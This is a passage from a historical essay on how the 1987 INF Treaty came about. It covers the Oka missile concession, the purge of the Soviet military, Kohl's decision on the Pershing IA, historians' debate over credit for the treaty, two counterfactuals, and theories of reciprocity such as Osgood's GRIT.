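An agreement on intermediate-range missiles would have left both sides free to build missiles with slightly shorter ranges. The Soviet Union already had hundreds of these, and the United States had deployed none. On 10 April, during a visit to Prague, Gorbachev proposed to freeze and then reduce these shorter-range missiles.

Shultz arrived in Moscow three days later. The Senate had urged him not to go because Marine guards at the American embassy had been accused of spying, allegations later shown to rest on coerced confessions. Shultz wanted the treaty to give the United States the right to match whatever shorter-range missiles the Soviet Union kept. Gorbachev replied that it would be simpler for both sides to have none. Shultz had no authority to accept this "double zero", which extended the zero option to missiles with ranges down to 500 kilometres.

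Gorbachev complained repeatedly that the Americans kept demanding concessions. "I'm weeping for you," Shultz told him. Zubok's article in the Boston Review records a friendlier exchange about how the Senate would receive a treaty. Gorbachev offered to send some of his own people to help Shultz defend it. Shultz said this might work if they testified that the treaty was bad for the Soviet Union.

The most controversial concession was to include a new mobile missile that the Soviet army called the Oka and NATO called the SS-23. Soviet officials said its range was 400 kilometres, which would have put it outside the treaty. Shultz insisted on including it and warned that the United States would otherwise deploy something similar in Europe. Shevardnadze agreed in principle on 13 April, and Gorbachev confirmed it the next day.

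The two men made this concession behind the army's back. Akhromeyev normally attended any meeting about INF missiles, but he and the diplomat Georgy Kornienko later wrote that Gorbachev and Shevardnadze had deliberately left him out of this one. He joined the talks on 14 April only after they had moved on to strategic weapons. Newspaper reports the next day implied that he had been there throughout. Shevardnadze later told his critics that Akhromeyev had sat beside Gorbachev during the discussion, but the transcripts that Savranskaya and Blanton examined show that he had not.

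Gorbachev was little more open with his civilian colleagues. He told the Politburo on 16 April that the conversation with Shultz had been good but empty, and apparently did not mention the Oka. He announced the decision to them only on 9 July, after NATO had accepted the double zero. If he had made the concession mainly to impress Western opinion, he would have had every reason to publicise it. He seems instead to have wanted an agreement badly enough to hide part of what he had conceded from the people who would object.

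In October 1987 the officials who prepared Soviet arms control policy received a paper that put the real range of a modified Oka missile at up to 600 kilometres. The paper recommended not telling the Americans, continuing to claim 400 kilometres, and proposing to lower the treaty's limit to match, which would also have covered a planned American missile, the Lance-2. Shultz therefore had good grounds for demanding the Oka's inclusion, even if he could not prove its range. Giving it up was not quite the free gift that Soviet officers later described, and the army was partly complaining about losing a weapon it had described misleadingly.

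### Rust's flight and the purge of the army

Many officers saw the concession as treason. Sergei Sokolov, the defence minister, had supported untying the package in February, but in the Central Committee's building he called the surrender of the Oka a "state crime".

On 28 May, Mathias Rust, a West German amateur pilot, flew a single-engined Cessna from Finland to Moscow, circled the Kremlin and landed beside Red Square. Soviet air defences had failed to stop him. Gorbachev humiliated the military leadership at a Politburo meeting, with eager support from colleagues as different as Ligachev and Shevardnadze. The defence minister, Sokolov, resigned on the spot, and more than 150 officers were put on trial and lost their posts. Sokolov's successor, Dmitry Yazov, knew little about arms control and was unlikely to resist. By the end of 1988 Gorbachev had replaced the entire top level of the ministry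 and the General Staff, and the commanders of all the military districts.

Rust's flight came six weeks after the concession and made it easier to keep. When officers tried to reopen the question that summer and autumn, the leadership threatened them with party discipline. Some never signed the internal agreement to include the Oka, and the rest gave way only about a week before the Washington summit. Gorbachev recalled in 2012 that the defence ministry and the arms industry had reached a consensus in favour of the treaty, but they did so only after he had removed or silenced the people who disagreed.

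This episode considerably strengthens the Soviet-reform explanation. Western protesters had no influence over the Soviet army, and there is no sign that Western firmness made its leaders want to give up the Oka. The decision depended on a general secretary who was willing to deceive his generals and powerful enough to dismiss them. He was also lucky that Rust's flight gave him an excuse for a purge. Otherwise he would have needed another one, and the opposition would have had more time to organise.

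### Unequal cuts and inspection

Even officers who disliked the Oka decision could see advantages in the rest of the treaty. The Soviet Union would destroy far more missiles than the United States, but it would no longer face the Pershing II. Gorbachev acknowledged the imbalance to the Politburo on 9 July but said that clearing Europe of nuclear weapons justified it. He also wanted a "third zero" for battlefield weapons. Two weeks later Moscow formally accepted a worldwide double zero, giving up the 100 warheads in Asia that Reagan had conceded at Reykjavik.

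Margaret Thatcher may have helped Gorbachev see how threatening Soviet forces looked from outside. When she visited Moscow at the end of March, she told him that the size of those forces and the invasions of Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 frightened Europeans. He repeated the point to the Politburo several times. She did not persuade him about nuclear weapons. On 1 April he told his advisers that he had reproached her for lending her authority to such a terrible weapon when "the whole world is protesting". He was still using the protests as an argument, although the largest had taken place more than three years earlier.

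Soviet acceptance of inspections removed what had long been the most respectable American objection to arms control. By late March Soviet negotiators were ready to accept inspections anywhere at any time, and in April Gorbachev offered Shultz a more thorough system than Washington was prepared to accept for itself. He insisted that the same rules apply to both sides, including those for monitoring missile factories.

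The Soviet change on inspection was even more striking in the talks on strategic weapons. At the Washington summit in December, Akhromeyev offered to let inspectors count the bombs on each bomber. "We cannot agree to that," Nitze replied. American officials had said for years that Soviet secrecy stood in the way of disarmament, but now they had their own secrets to protect. Matlock, by then the ambassador in Moscow, thought that this change had become a symbol of growing trust and had made the INF Treaty possible.

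### Kohl and the Pershing IA

NATO accepted the double zero on 12 June after a heated argument, in which Thatcher was the most doubtful. The remaining problem was West Germany's 72 Pershing IA missiles, which it had acquired in the 1960s. They had a range of 720 kilometres and would have carried American nuclear warheads in a war. Kohl had told the West German parliament on 4 June that they had never been part of the Geneva talks and could not be included in any zero solution. In early August Shevardnadze asked why West Germany was interfering in an agreement between the superpowers and putting a historic treaty at risk.

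Kohl gave way on 26 August, announcing that West Germany would dismantle the missiles if the superpowers ratified a treaty abolishing all their own missiles of this type, agreed on satisfactory verification and kept to their timetable. He overruled his critics in the cabinet by using the chancellor's constitutional right to set policy, which German chancellors rarely invoke in public.

In *West German Politics, the INF Treaty, and the Popular Dynamics of Peace*, Gassert argues that Kohl appeared to be yielding to foreign pressure but was mainly responding to opinion at home. The polls Gassert cites show how far public opinion had narrowed Kohl's options.

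| Date | West German opinion | Share |
|---|---|---|
| September 1983 | Felt anxious about threats from the East | 53% |
| Around the January 1987 election | Favoured abolishing all intermediate-range nuclear weapons | 60% |
| Around the January 1987 election | Favoured a zero option, among supporters of Kohl's Christian Democrats and their Bavarian allies | 47% |
| May 1987 | Thought nuclear weapons were still necessary to deter the Soviet Union | 18% |
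| May 1987 | Thought conventional weapons would deter it just as well | 57% |
| September 1987 | Did not think the East threatened West Germany | 63% |

The decline in fear of Moscow is more revealing than the 60 per cent support for abolition. Majorities had already opposed the new missiles in 1983, although Gassert calls the later figure a dramatic shift since then. Many of those people still voted for Kohl's coalition, probably partly because they feared Moscow more than the Pershing II. By 1987 most of them no longer felt that fear, and Kohl could not tell them to accept an unpopular weapon as protection against a threat they did not believe in.

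The Pershing IA was particularly hard to justify. It could hit targets only in Germany or nearby, and a popular saying was that the shorter the missiles, the deader the Germans. It was also becoming obsolete. Kohl would have had to modernise or replace it to keep it in service beyond 1992, which would have meant asking parliament for a new nuclear missile.

Kohl would probably have lost that vote. His coalition partners, the Free Democrats, had gained seats in January while his own party suffered heavy losses. Their leader, Genscher, had called in February for the West to take Gorbachev "at his word". In a Bundestag debate on 7 May, a Green deputy said that the Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats together had a majority for a double zero that made no exception for the Pershing IA. The Christian Democrats then lost ground in state elections in Hamburg and Kohl's home state, Rhineland-Palatinate,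 where the missiles had been a major issue. Kohl wrote in his memoirs that siding with Genscher had possibly saved him from a serious row in the coalition, but had led to a quarrel with his own side.

The party's past positions also made it vulnerable. In 1981 its defence experts and Franz Josef Strauß, the leader of its Bavarian sister party, had dismissed the zero option as a chimera. Geiger recounts in *Controversies Over the Double Zero Option* that they changed their line after Reagan adopted the option, and that Kohl campaigned on the slogan "Make peace with fewer weapons". Like Washington, they had borrowed the language of disarmament to get through the fight over deployment, and voters could now hold them to it.

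Pressure from abroad was less consistent. Britain and France at first supported Kohl because they did not want the superpowers bargaining over British and French nuclear weapons, but their support faded over the summer. American officials were still urging him in July to modernise the missiles. Yet Reagan later wrote that he had privately pleaded with Kohl to give them up, and American officials were relieved when he did. Kohl had another reason to please Moscow. The East German leader, Erich Honecker, was due to make his first visit to Bonn in September, and Kohl's government knew that the Soviet Union would not allow it if he kept the missiles. The visit was popular with West Germans, despite Honecker's own unpopularity.

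The peace movement was much weaker by then, and its Easter marches in 1987 drew far fewer people than those of four or five years earlier. When Kohl resisted the double zero, activists saw a chance to revive the movement and began planning large marches and blockades of the Pershing IA depots for the autumn. Gassert believes the prospect of another "hot autumn" made Kohl and his colleagues reconsider. That is plausible, but there is better evidence that the coalition and the elections influenced them. Kohl's announcement removed the reason for the protests before the activists could test how much support they had.

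So the movement's position won a majority while the movement was shrinking. Kohl had defied huge crowds in 1983, but in 1987 he gave way without a mass demonstration. The size of the protests evidently mattered less than whether his voters feared the Soviet Union, and Gorbachev had done more than anyone to reduce that fear. Among historians, Jeffrey Herf credits Gorbachev, while Wittner sees a delayed victory for the movement.

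The German evidence suggests that Gorbachev made the missiles seem unnecessary, while years of campaigning had already persuaded a large part of the public, most Social Democrats and some of Kohl's own supporters that they should be removed. If the public had never argued about nuclear weapons, it might have lost interest in 72 old missiles once it was less frightened. This is the best-documented case for the conditional explanation, although it concerns the last obstacle to a treaty that was already close. Gorbachev had dropped so many other demands that he might also have dropped his demand to remove these missiles.

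### The last months and the conservative critics

The Pershing IA remained an obstacle for a few more weeks. The United States would not promise in writing to destroy the warheads, and Moscow suspected that Washington was going back on the deal. American officials eventually refused to negotiate about an ally's weapons but assured Soviet negotiators that they would not reuse the warheads in another form. Shultz and Shevardnadze announced an agreement in principle in September.

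Gorbachev then tried one last time to make progress on strategic weapons. When Shultz came to Moscow on 23 October, Gorbachev pressed him to start drafting the main terms of a strategic treaty, accused the Americans of squeezing as much as possible out of him and refused to set a date for the summit. Five days later he wrote to Reagan and offered to come in early December anyway. Reagan conceded nothing on SDI, and his instructions for the summit were that it must not complicate the programme. Gorbachev had separated the INF agreement from the package partly to speed up a strategic treaty, but Reagan left office without one.

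In Washington the strongest opposition to the treaty came from the right. The Conservative Caucus, a lobby group, took out full-page advertisements denouncing it as appeasement. Robert Dole, the Republican leader in the Senate, said he did not trust Gorbachev and accused Reagan of forcing the treaty on the allies. Senator Jesse Helms charged the administration with misrepresenting it. In West Germany Strauß called Kohl's decision on the Pershing IA "totally irresponsible" and compared the public mood to the appeasement of Hitler.

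Nixon, Kissinger and Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, made the more serious objection that the treaty would remove nuclear weapons from Europe while leaving the Soviet Union with far larger conventional forces. This was a new form of the adversary argument. In 1982 its supporters had warned that Moscow would never give up its missiles if the West showed restraint. Now that Moscow was giving them up, the critics said it would gain from doing so. They had a point, since Akhromeyev had seen the same advantage in abolishing nuclear weapons. But Gorbachev was by then willing to reduce conventional forces as well, and when he raised the subject at the summit, Reagan was unprepared to discuss it.

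Many of the people who had argued hardest for Western strength did not regard the INF Treaty as their goal, and some tried to stop it. Shultz told Reagan that the real opposition was "all from the GOP side". Their opposition complicates the argument that Western strength produced the treaty, though Western missiles may still have driven Moscow to make concessions.

The public was much less worried. US government polling found that large majorities in Britain, West Germany and Italy, and a narrow one in France, viewed Gorbachev more favourably than Reagan. A Washington Post poll published a week after the signing found that 65 per cent of Americans had a favourable impression of Gorbachev and 61 per cent of Reagan. Reagan's approval rating had risen from 50 to 58 per cent.

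Some American officials still thought nothing important had changed in Moscow. On 24 November, two weeks before the summit, Robert Gates of the CIA wrote that Gorbachev's reforms were a breathing space before a further increase in Soviet power, and that Gorbachev would agree only to reductions that protected existing Soviet advantages. In Washington, Gorbachev signed a treaty that gave up the Soviet lead in INF missiles. Within a year he had also announced cuts in Soviet conventional forces.

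## 1988 to 2026: the argument over who deserves the credit

The US Senate approved the INF Treaty on 27 May 1988 by 93 votes to 5. Politicians, former protesters and scholars were already arguing about who had made it possible, and the argument continued after the treaty ended. They mostly agree about what happened but disagree about which parts would have happened anyway.

### Peace through strength

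President George Bush gave the best-known version of the strength explanation while running for re-election in 1992. "We didn't listen to the nuclear freeze crowd," he said. "We said 'peace through strength,' and it worked." Wittner quotes him in the Boston Review to refute him.

The first of Bush's two claims is untrue. The administration he served in took the freeze seriously enough to campaign against it for a year. Bush toured Western Europe to defend the administration's nuclear policies, and in November 1983 he warned the colleagues planning Reagan's conciliatory speech that the public was uneasy.

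The claim that strength worked has had more careful advocates. The historian John Lewis Gaddis made the case in a 1989 article, *Hanging Tough Paid Off*. Jeffrey Herf's *War by Other Means* (1991) treats the missile dispute as a political battle over West Germany, which Moscow lost when the Bundestag voted for deployment.

Their case is most convincing when limited to the missiles themselves. Before the deployment, Moscow never offered to give up the SS-20. Afterwards, the United States had missiles in Europe that Soviet leaders badly wanted removed. Gorbachev wrote in his memoirs, in a passage quoted by Gassert and colleagues, that the treaty "removed a pistol held to our head". He had reason to stress what he got in return, because many Russians were then accusing him of giving too much away, but he had used almost the same image in private in 1986.

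The political scientist Henry Nau has defended the broader claim that Reagan's military build-up put the Soviet Union in an untenable position and Gorbachev merely adjusted to it. Chernyaev, Dobrynin and Gorbachev all denied that American military power had intimidated them, though one would expect them to say so. Moscow first responded to the American missiles by leaving the talks and stationing more of its own in Eastern Europe, which is a better reason to doubt Nau's claim. If pressure alone had been enough, it should have worked on Andropov and Chernenko too.

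*Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that Washington used the START talks on strategic weapons in the 1980s and early 1990s to tip the nuclear balance against the Soviet Union. Both sides claimed to want "strategic stability", but the 1991 treaty followed the American idea of what that required. This is good evidence that American officials kept competing while they disarmed. It explains what the United States gained once Moscow wanted agreements, but not why Moscow wanted them.

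The simple view of Reagan as a hardliner survives in American politics. In March 2023, after a Russian jet collided with an American drone over the Black Sea, Senator Lindsey Graham said that Reagan "would start shooting Russian planes down". The New Republic calls this a cartoonish picture of Reagan's foreign policy. In 1983, two months after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, Reagan asked his staff to plan a dialogue with Moscow.

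### Gorbachev's ideas and Soviet decline

Two books set out the case for reform in Moscow as the main cause. Archie Brown's *The Gorbachev Factor* (1996) emphasises how much a general secretary could change through his appointments. Robert English's *Russia and the Idea of the West* (2000) is about the ideas the appointees brought with them. The arguments fit together, since Yakovlev, Shevardnadze and Chernyaev could not have changed policy from the jobs they held before 1985. The political scientist Janice Gross Stein adds that Gorbachev took office with few fixed views on security and learned from Soviet specialists, from foreign leaders and by trial and error.

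Zubok puts more weight on personality. Stalin, Khrushchev and Brezhnev had all been absorbed in nuclear weapons, but Gorbachev rose through agricultural administration and first encountered the subject only about five years before he took power. He had almost nothing invested in the arms race. During a simulated nuclear attack, his staff asked him to order retaliation. He recalled answering, "I will not press the button even for training purposes." Zubok, writing in the Boston Review, thinks disarmament became part of a "messianic utopianism" that Gorbachev needed to keep his domestic reforms going. Zubok also thinks Gorbachev imprudently gave up the idea of national interest, and that this helps explain why the Soviet Union disappeared so quickly.

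Much of this evidence comes from Gorbachev and people loyal to him, including the story about the button, which he told an interviewer in 1994. His actions are harder to dismiss. By 1985 the whole Politburo favoured arms talks, but most of its members and nearly all the generals still wanted equal forces. Gorbachev accepted unequal cuts and removed the officers who objected.

The main challenge to this view comes from scholars who think the ideas followed from economic trouble. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000), in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, argue that changes in global production put far more pressure on Soviet foreign policy than earlier writers had recognised. Western companies were spreading production and technology across borders, while the Soviet bloc remained largely cut off. In their account, a Soviet leader of the 1980s had to reduce the cost of competing with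 the West, and new thinking gave him a respectable way to describe doing so.

English replied that Soviet hard-liners had other options and that many of them never accepted the need to retreat. Brooks and Wohlforth responded in 2002 in *From Old Thinking to New Thinking in Qualitative Research*. They had claimed a consensus only among political leaders, and only about reducing the armed forces and the cost of empire. Whether the army shared that view is still disputed.

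The INF Treaty fits their argument rather badly. It covered so few of the world's nuclear weapons that it can have saved little money, and the Oka was expensive to destroy. Economic decline gave Soviet leaders a good reason to want a calmer relationship with the West, but it does not explain why they gave up a new missile that the generals wanted to keep, or let foreign inspectors into their bases. Those decisions depended much more on who was in charge.

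### The movement's claim

Wittner starts with the people Reagan appointed. By November 1981, Reagan's administration included 32 members of the Committee on the Present Danger, a group that had led the opposition to Carter's arms control. Richard Perle, a member, told the press he did not believe treaties with Moscow would make the world safer. Wittner asks why such people ended up proposing to abolish a class of missiles, and his answer relies heavily on what they told him.

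Officials who disliked the movement had no obvious reason to exaggerate its influence, so their testimony deserves some weight. But they were answering a historian of the movement more than a decade later, when the Cold War had ended well and admitting the movement's influence could no longer hurt them. The interviews are also mostly about Washington, so they are much more useful for explaining why the United States made its offers than why Moscow finally accepted one.

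David Cortright, who led the American disarmament group SANE in the 1980s, goes further, writing that "in some respects the peace movement owns this agreement" in an article excerpted in History News Network's *Peace Studies Historian*. He argues that protest made the INF talks start earlier. Weinberger had told a meeting of Catholic bishops that the administration would not negotiate seriously until the United States had rearmed, which he expected to take eight years, but the talks opened at the end of November 1981, little more than ten months after Reagan's inauguration.

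British records support Cortright, although one could object that NATO had promised talks in 1979 and that Carter's officials had already held exploratory ones in October 1980. In the volume by Gassert and colleagues, Barton cites a Foreign Office paper from early 1981 that called new talks "a political sine qua non" for deploying the missiles, particularly in West Germany. The growth of anti-nuclear feeling had persuaded British officials of this months before the great marches. They wanted negotiations so that they could install the missiles, which the movement opposed.

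The same records show that governments could easily resist the movement. In October 1982 the British defence secretary, John Nott, suggested an independent arms control initiative, so that the government would stop looking like "the creature of the Americans". Francis Pym, the foreign secretary, warned Thatcher that any sign of second thoughts could endanger the whole deployment. Britain kept supporting the zero option, although its officials privately disliked it and were studying alternatives.

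The best evidence that the movement influenced Moscow is still Evangelista's account of the test moratorium. The moratorium depended on a few scientists with access to Gorbachev. Cary credits Schmidt with preparing both the West's response to the SS-20 and the peaceful end of the crisis. He thinks the protesters made many errors of judgement, and that their legacy was to draw more citizens into decisions about weapons and technology. He may be right about the protests of 1983, but he undervalues the scientists, who achieved more in Moscow than any of the marches did.

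### Why the same ideas fared differently

The political scientist Thomas Risse, who used to publish as Risse-Kappen, began as a member of a Catholic peace movement. In *Domestic Politics and Norm Diffusion in International Relations*, he recalls that his research soon led him away from its slogans. The West German movement blamed Reagan for NATO's nuclear policy. But when Risse traced the alliance's decisions from 1979 to the treaty, he found that the West German government had shaped them at every step and had strongly influenced Washington even under Reagan. This conclusion is more credible because it was awkward for his own side.

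He also found that the movement's demands helped create a new agreement among West German parties on "common security", the idea that neither side could make itself safe at the other's expense. This prepared West Germans to welcome Gorbachev when he began saying similar things. An international commission under the Swedish politician Olof Palme had published a report on common security in 1982. One of the commission's members, Georgi Arbatov, ran a Moscow institute for the study of the United States and joined Gorbachev's circle of advisers after the Geneva summit.

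In a 1994 article, *Ideas Do Not Float Freely*, Risse asked why such ideas had much more effect in some countries than others. He concluded that the difference depended on how each political system connected society to the state. His account of the superpowers resembles Evangelista's, with power concentrated in Moscow and dispersed in Washington. In West Germany, ideas moved slowly through the parties and large organisations, but were hard to dislodge once these institutions had accepted them.

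This makes sense of some otherwise odd results. The freeze campaign won votes across the United States but never obtained a freeze. Western scientists helped bring about a halt to Soviet nuclear testing, although they had no voters in the Soviet Union. Kohl ignored huge crowds in 1983 and gave way in 1987, when the movement was small but most of parliament had come to share its view of the missiles.

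An explanation with so many parts can be made to fit almost any outcome, so it is useful only if it rules something out. The conditional explanation would be wrong if the movements could have won the treaty from an unreformed Soviet leadership. It would explain little if Gorbachev could have obtained the same treaty from Western governments that had never faced protest.

Four books published since 2020 have added causes without removing any. Simon Miles, in *Engaging the Evil Empire*, follows contacts between the superpowers from 1980 to 1985 and so finds a move towards diplomacy before Gorbachev took power. Susan Colbourn's *Euromissiles* is about how the missiles strained NATO. Henry Maar's *Freeze!* and Stephanie Freeman's *Dreams for a Decade* give activists a larger role, and Freeman treats Reagan and Gorbachev as fellow nuclear abolitionists.

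The 2021 volume by Gassert and colleagues contains conflicting views. Tapio Juntunen sees widespread agreement among historians that the anti-nuclear campaign decisively affected NATO's decisions, but the editors report that other historians are more guarded. Claudia Kemper thinks it makes little sense to award victory to either the movement or the diplomats, because protest helped make the abolition of these missiles thinkable and negotiators then had to arrange it. On the Soviet side, Savranskaya and Blanton connect the abolition plan with the General Staff's earlier doubts about fighting a nuclear war in Europe. The plan's military origin was already known, because Akhromeyev and Kornienko had described their part in it in a 1992 memoir.

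### How far to trust the sources

Most people who wrote memoirs about the treaty wanted either to claim credit or to escape blame. Shevardnadze was wrong about who attended the meeting where the Soviet side gave up the Oka missile, and according to Zubok, Shultz left the concession out of his memoirs. Akhromeyev was right about the meeting, but he had presented the paper on the missile's true range. Memoirs are most useful when their writers admit something embarrassing, as Thatcher did about the zero option.

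Interviews can supply evidence that nobody wrote down. At the end of the Cold War, Pentagon contractors interviewed Soviet planners and officials. Vitaly Kataev, who had worked in the Central Committee's defence industry department, told them that the defence minister and a few party secretaries had chosen the SS-20 without expert advice, under pressure from missile designers and factories. If he was right, we can infer little from that choice about whether Soviet leaders were frightened or aggressive, because they may hardly have considered the missile's political effect. But this is one man's recollection of a decision made many years earlier.

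The available records make some explanations easier to support than others. Gorbachev's aides kept detailed notes, and his foundation has published many of them, so we know a good deal about how the reformers saw their own decisions. Historians still have no access to the Soviet General Staff's files, and papers from former Warsaw Pact countries fill only part of the gap. This imbalance probably makes Gorbachev's circle look more important than it was, and it hides much of what the Pershing II meant to Soviet planners. Western records are fuller, although Barton noted in 2021 that Britain had yet to release important files from 1986 to 1988. Evidence that protest affected Western governments is therefore easier to find than evidence that it affected Moscow.

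Better archives might not end the dispute. In *Ideology and the Cold War*, Wohlforth accepts that new evidence never settles such a debate by itself, though he thinks it helps more when the rival claims are sharply stated. For example, Trachtenberg reports in *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics* that Wohlforth suggested new ideas began to reach the top Soviet leadership in 1982 and 1983, when economic decline had become undeniable. Zubok finds Moscow analysts writing about "new thinking" in the same two years. Western protests were also enormous in those years, so the dates fit the movement explanation just as well.

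### Two counterfactuals

The table gives the most likely fate of the treaty's main terms in two hypothetical cases. In the first, Gorbachev comes to power as he did, but no mass movement opposes the missiles in the West. In the second, the movements exist, but the Politburo chooses a healthy leader with Andropov's views in March 1985. The table's entries are judgements, and those for the second case are less certain.

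| Term | Gorbachev without the movements | The movements and another Andropov |
|---|---|---|
| Some limit on INF missiles | Very likely | Possible by the end of the 1980s |
| No INF missiles in Europe | More likely than not | Unlikely |
| Destruction of the Oka | Likely, if the rest was agreed | Very unlikely |
| Inspectors at missile bases | Likely, perhaps later | Unlikely |
| Removal of West Germany's Pershing IA | Doubtful | The question would probably not have come up |

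Without the movements, Gorbachev would still have had a weak economy and American missiles within a few minutes of Moscow, and the General Staff would still have drafted its abolition plan. Gorbachev would therefore have wanted an agreement anyway. The Soviet-reform explanation holds without the movements, and so does the claim that the Pershing II gave him a reason to bargain.

Without the movements, the difference would have been on the Western side. Michael Quinlan, the leading thinker on deterrence at the British defence ministry, believed that NATO needed missiles of this range whether or not the Soviet Union had any, because they filled a gap between battlefield weapons and an all-out nuclear war. Barton describes the British attitude to arms control as "the price, not the prize". Quinlan's reasoning left no room for a zero option, whereas Schmidt's did, because Schmidt was worried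 about the imbalance that the SS-20 had created. With no frightened public to satisfy, NATO might never have promised to give up all its missiles of this range, and in 1987 its governments could have offered Gorbachev equal numbers instead.

Reagan might have agreed to eliminate the missiles anyway. He had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons long before the marches and badly needed a success after Iran-Contra. But he would have had to overrule his allies and much of his own government without being able to remind them that they had been promising this for six years. A treaty that left some missiles on each side seems at least as plausible as the one he signed. The movement can therefore still explain the treaty's terms, and perhaps how quickly the West accepted them, but it explains less well why there was a treaty at all.

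It is harder to say how much Gorbachev's own thinking would have changed without the marches. Arbatov might still have had his foreign colleagues, and Velikhov his contacts with American physicists. Scientists from the two blocs had been meeting since the 1950s. No document shows which lessons Soviet reformers took from these experts and which they took from watching the crowds. The crowds may also have delayed an agreement, as Matlock thought at the time, by giving Moscow hope that NATO would give way. The Soviets refused to negotiate for a year after the missiles arrived, which suggests that any such delay was short.

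The second counterfactual is close to what happened in 1983. The movements were at their largest, and Andropov still did not give up the SS-20. He also faced reluctance from his own allies. The East German leader, Honecker, cautiously distanced himself from Soviet plans to put more missiles in his country, and the Czechoslovak government needed a great deal of persuading, but Moscow went ahead in both countries. If protest could not persuade Andropov then, a smaller movement would hardly have persuaded someone like him in 1987, so the claim that the movements could have won the treaty alone is wrong.

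Another leader like Andropov would have shown some flexibility. Andropov himself halted anti-satellite tests, and Chernenko returned to the INF talks with the American missiles still in place. If Brooks and Wohlforth are right about economic decline, any Soviet leader would eventually have looked for ways to reduce the competition. Even Gromyko, who had helped defeat Schmidt's compromise in 1979, suggested in February 1987 that Moscow separate the SS-20 from the package. But by then Gorbachev had moved him out of the foreign ministry and made such ideas acceptable.

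A cautious leader might have accepted something like Nitze's 1982 formula, with fewer missiles on both sides. He would have had much less reason than Gorbachev to drop the demand for limits on SDI, which the General Staff regarded as the greater danger. Nothing in the record suggests that he would have deceived his own generals to give up the Oka. Western strength can still explain why Moscow kept talking, and economic decline can explain why it sought some kind of settlement. But the 1987 treaty, with its unequal cuts and its inspectors, seems to have required Gorbachev.

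Andropov led the country for only fifteen months and was ill for much of that time, so nobody knows what he would have done after five more years of economic trouble. He had also brought Gorbachev into the small group that discussed the most sensitive state business. The General Staff's files, which remain closed, might show whether its officers would have recommended giving up the SS-20 under a leader less eager to disarm.

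## Theories of reciprocity: why some concessions are believed

Soviet concessions could produce a treaty only if Western governments thought them worth answering. In 1986 the Reagan administration refused to join Gorbachev's halt to nuclear testing, but a year later it signed the INF Treaty with him. Since the early 1960s, psychologists and political scientists have tried to explain why governments answer some conciliatory acts and dismiss others. Their work is relevant to the conditional explanation because protest can make a government more willing to accept an uncertain offer, and can make the offer easier or harder to believe.

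### Osgood's graduated steps

The psychologist Charles Osgood set out the best-known strategy in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He called it Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT, and described it as an arms race in reverse. Each superpower already answered the other's threats with threats, so he hoped each would also answer restraint with restraint. He had made this case to a Harvard disarmament group the previous autumn, according to the student newspaper's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961).

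Under GRIT, a government announces a small conciliatory act, invites its rival to respond, and carries out the act whether or not the rival agrees. It then takes further steps of different kinds, continuing for a while even if the rival does not respond, and accepts larger risks only as the rival reciprocates. According to the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions 50 Years Ago and Today*, Osgood wanted each step to be small and reversible enough not to endanger American security. A government that followed his advice would keep its main forces until the other side had made concessions too.

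President John F. Kennedy knew the book. In June 1963 he gave a conciliatory speech, and within two months the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on an emergency hotline and a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni later called this a successful experiment in the method. But the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev eight months before the speech, so they might have reached these agreements without it.

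Gorbachev's test moratorium resembled a GRIT step, although the political scientist Alexander George thought it had too many conditions. Gorbachev kept extending it without an American response, as Osgood would have advised. Bidgood and Revill suggest that governments discuss such steps privately before announcing them, so that rivals are less likely to dismiss them as propaganda. Gorbachev had written to Reagan before announcing the moratorium, but to no effect.

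Osgood insisted on small, reversible steps. These protect an honest government from being exploited, but a dishonest government could take them just as safely. His answer to this problem was persistence, since a long series of small sacrifices might persuade a rival when a single one would not.

### Did the superpowers reciprocate?

Experiments with games gave some support to answering in kind. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both refuse than if both cooperate. In 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran a computer tournament in which 15 strategies played the game repeatedly against one another. The winner, tit-for-tat, cooperated on the first move and then copied its opponent's previous move. It won again in a second tournament of 63 strategies, although the entrants had seen the earlier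 results.

Governments have more trouble than computer programs in telling what the other side has just done. Tit-for-tat does worse when players can make mistakes or misread each other, because one error can start a long exchange of retaliation. More forgiving versions do better in these conditions. Crescenzi, Best and Kwon (2010), in *Reciprocity in International Studies*, cite Axelrod and Robert Keohane's view that the détente of the 1970s broke down partly in this way, with each superpower thinking the other was taking advantage of its restraint.

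In *Three-Way Street*, Goldstein and Freeman (1990) looked for reciprocity in relations between the United States, the Soviet Union and China from 1948 to 1989. They used event data, which researchers compile from news reports by scoring what one government did or said to another on a scale from cooperative to hostile. The total score for a period roughly measures how friendly one government was to another.

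They analysed three such data sets with vector autoregression, a statistical method that estimates how much each government's behaviour depends on its own past behaviour and how much on the others' recent actions. If Washington became friendlier after Moscow did, and by more than Washington's own past behaviour would predict, that was evidence of reciprocity.

Goldstein and Freeman found reciprocity in the behaviour of the United States, the Soviet Union and China, along with a good deal of inertia. The United States reciprocated more strongly than the Soviet Union, though less consistently over time. China mattered mainly to Moscow, since Soviet–Chinese relations worsened as each country's relations with Washington improved. In a later article, *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations* (1991), they described great-power behaviour as a fairly stable mixture of routine and reciprocity.

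None of the three governments tended to become more cooperative after hostile treatment. This counts against the broadest version of the strength explanation, in which American pressure in general made Moscow yield. It is weaker evidence against the narrower claim about the Pershing II, because the method detects replies to recent acts better than it detects the effects of missiles that stay in place for years.

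The two men also simulated different strategies, and a form of GRIT in which one side steadily increased its cooperation did best. They then examined six real initiatives, including the test moratorium, and thought Gorbachev's policy amounted to a "super-version" of GRIT.

Other researchers have disputed how quickly states reciprocate. Sheen Rajmaira and Michael Ward studied the same three countries and found little sign that they reciprocated in the short term. Governments mostly continued as they had before, and relations returned to a long-run level after each crisis. *Detecting reciprocity at a global scale* (Frank, Obradovich and colleagues, 2018) used a newer method and a much larger data set, and found reciprocity between many pairs of countries. Reciprocity therefore seems fairly common, but Goldstein's later work suggests that states usually return less than they receive.

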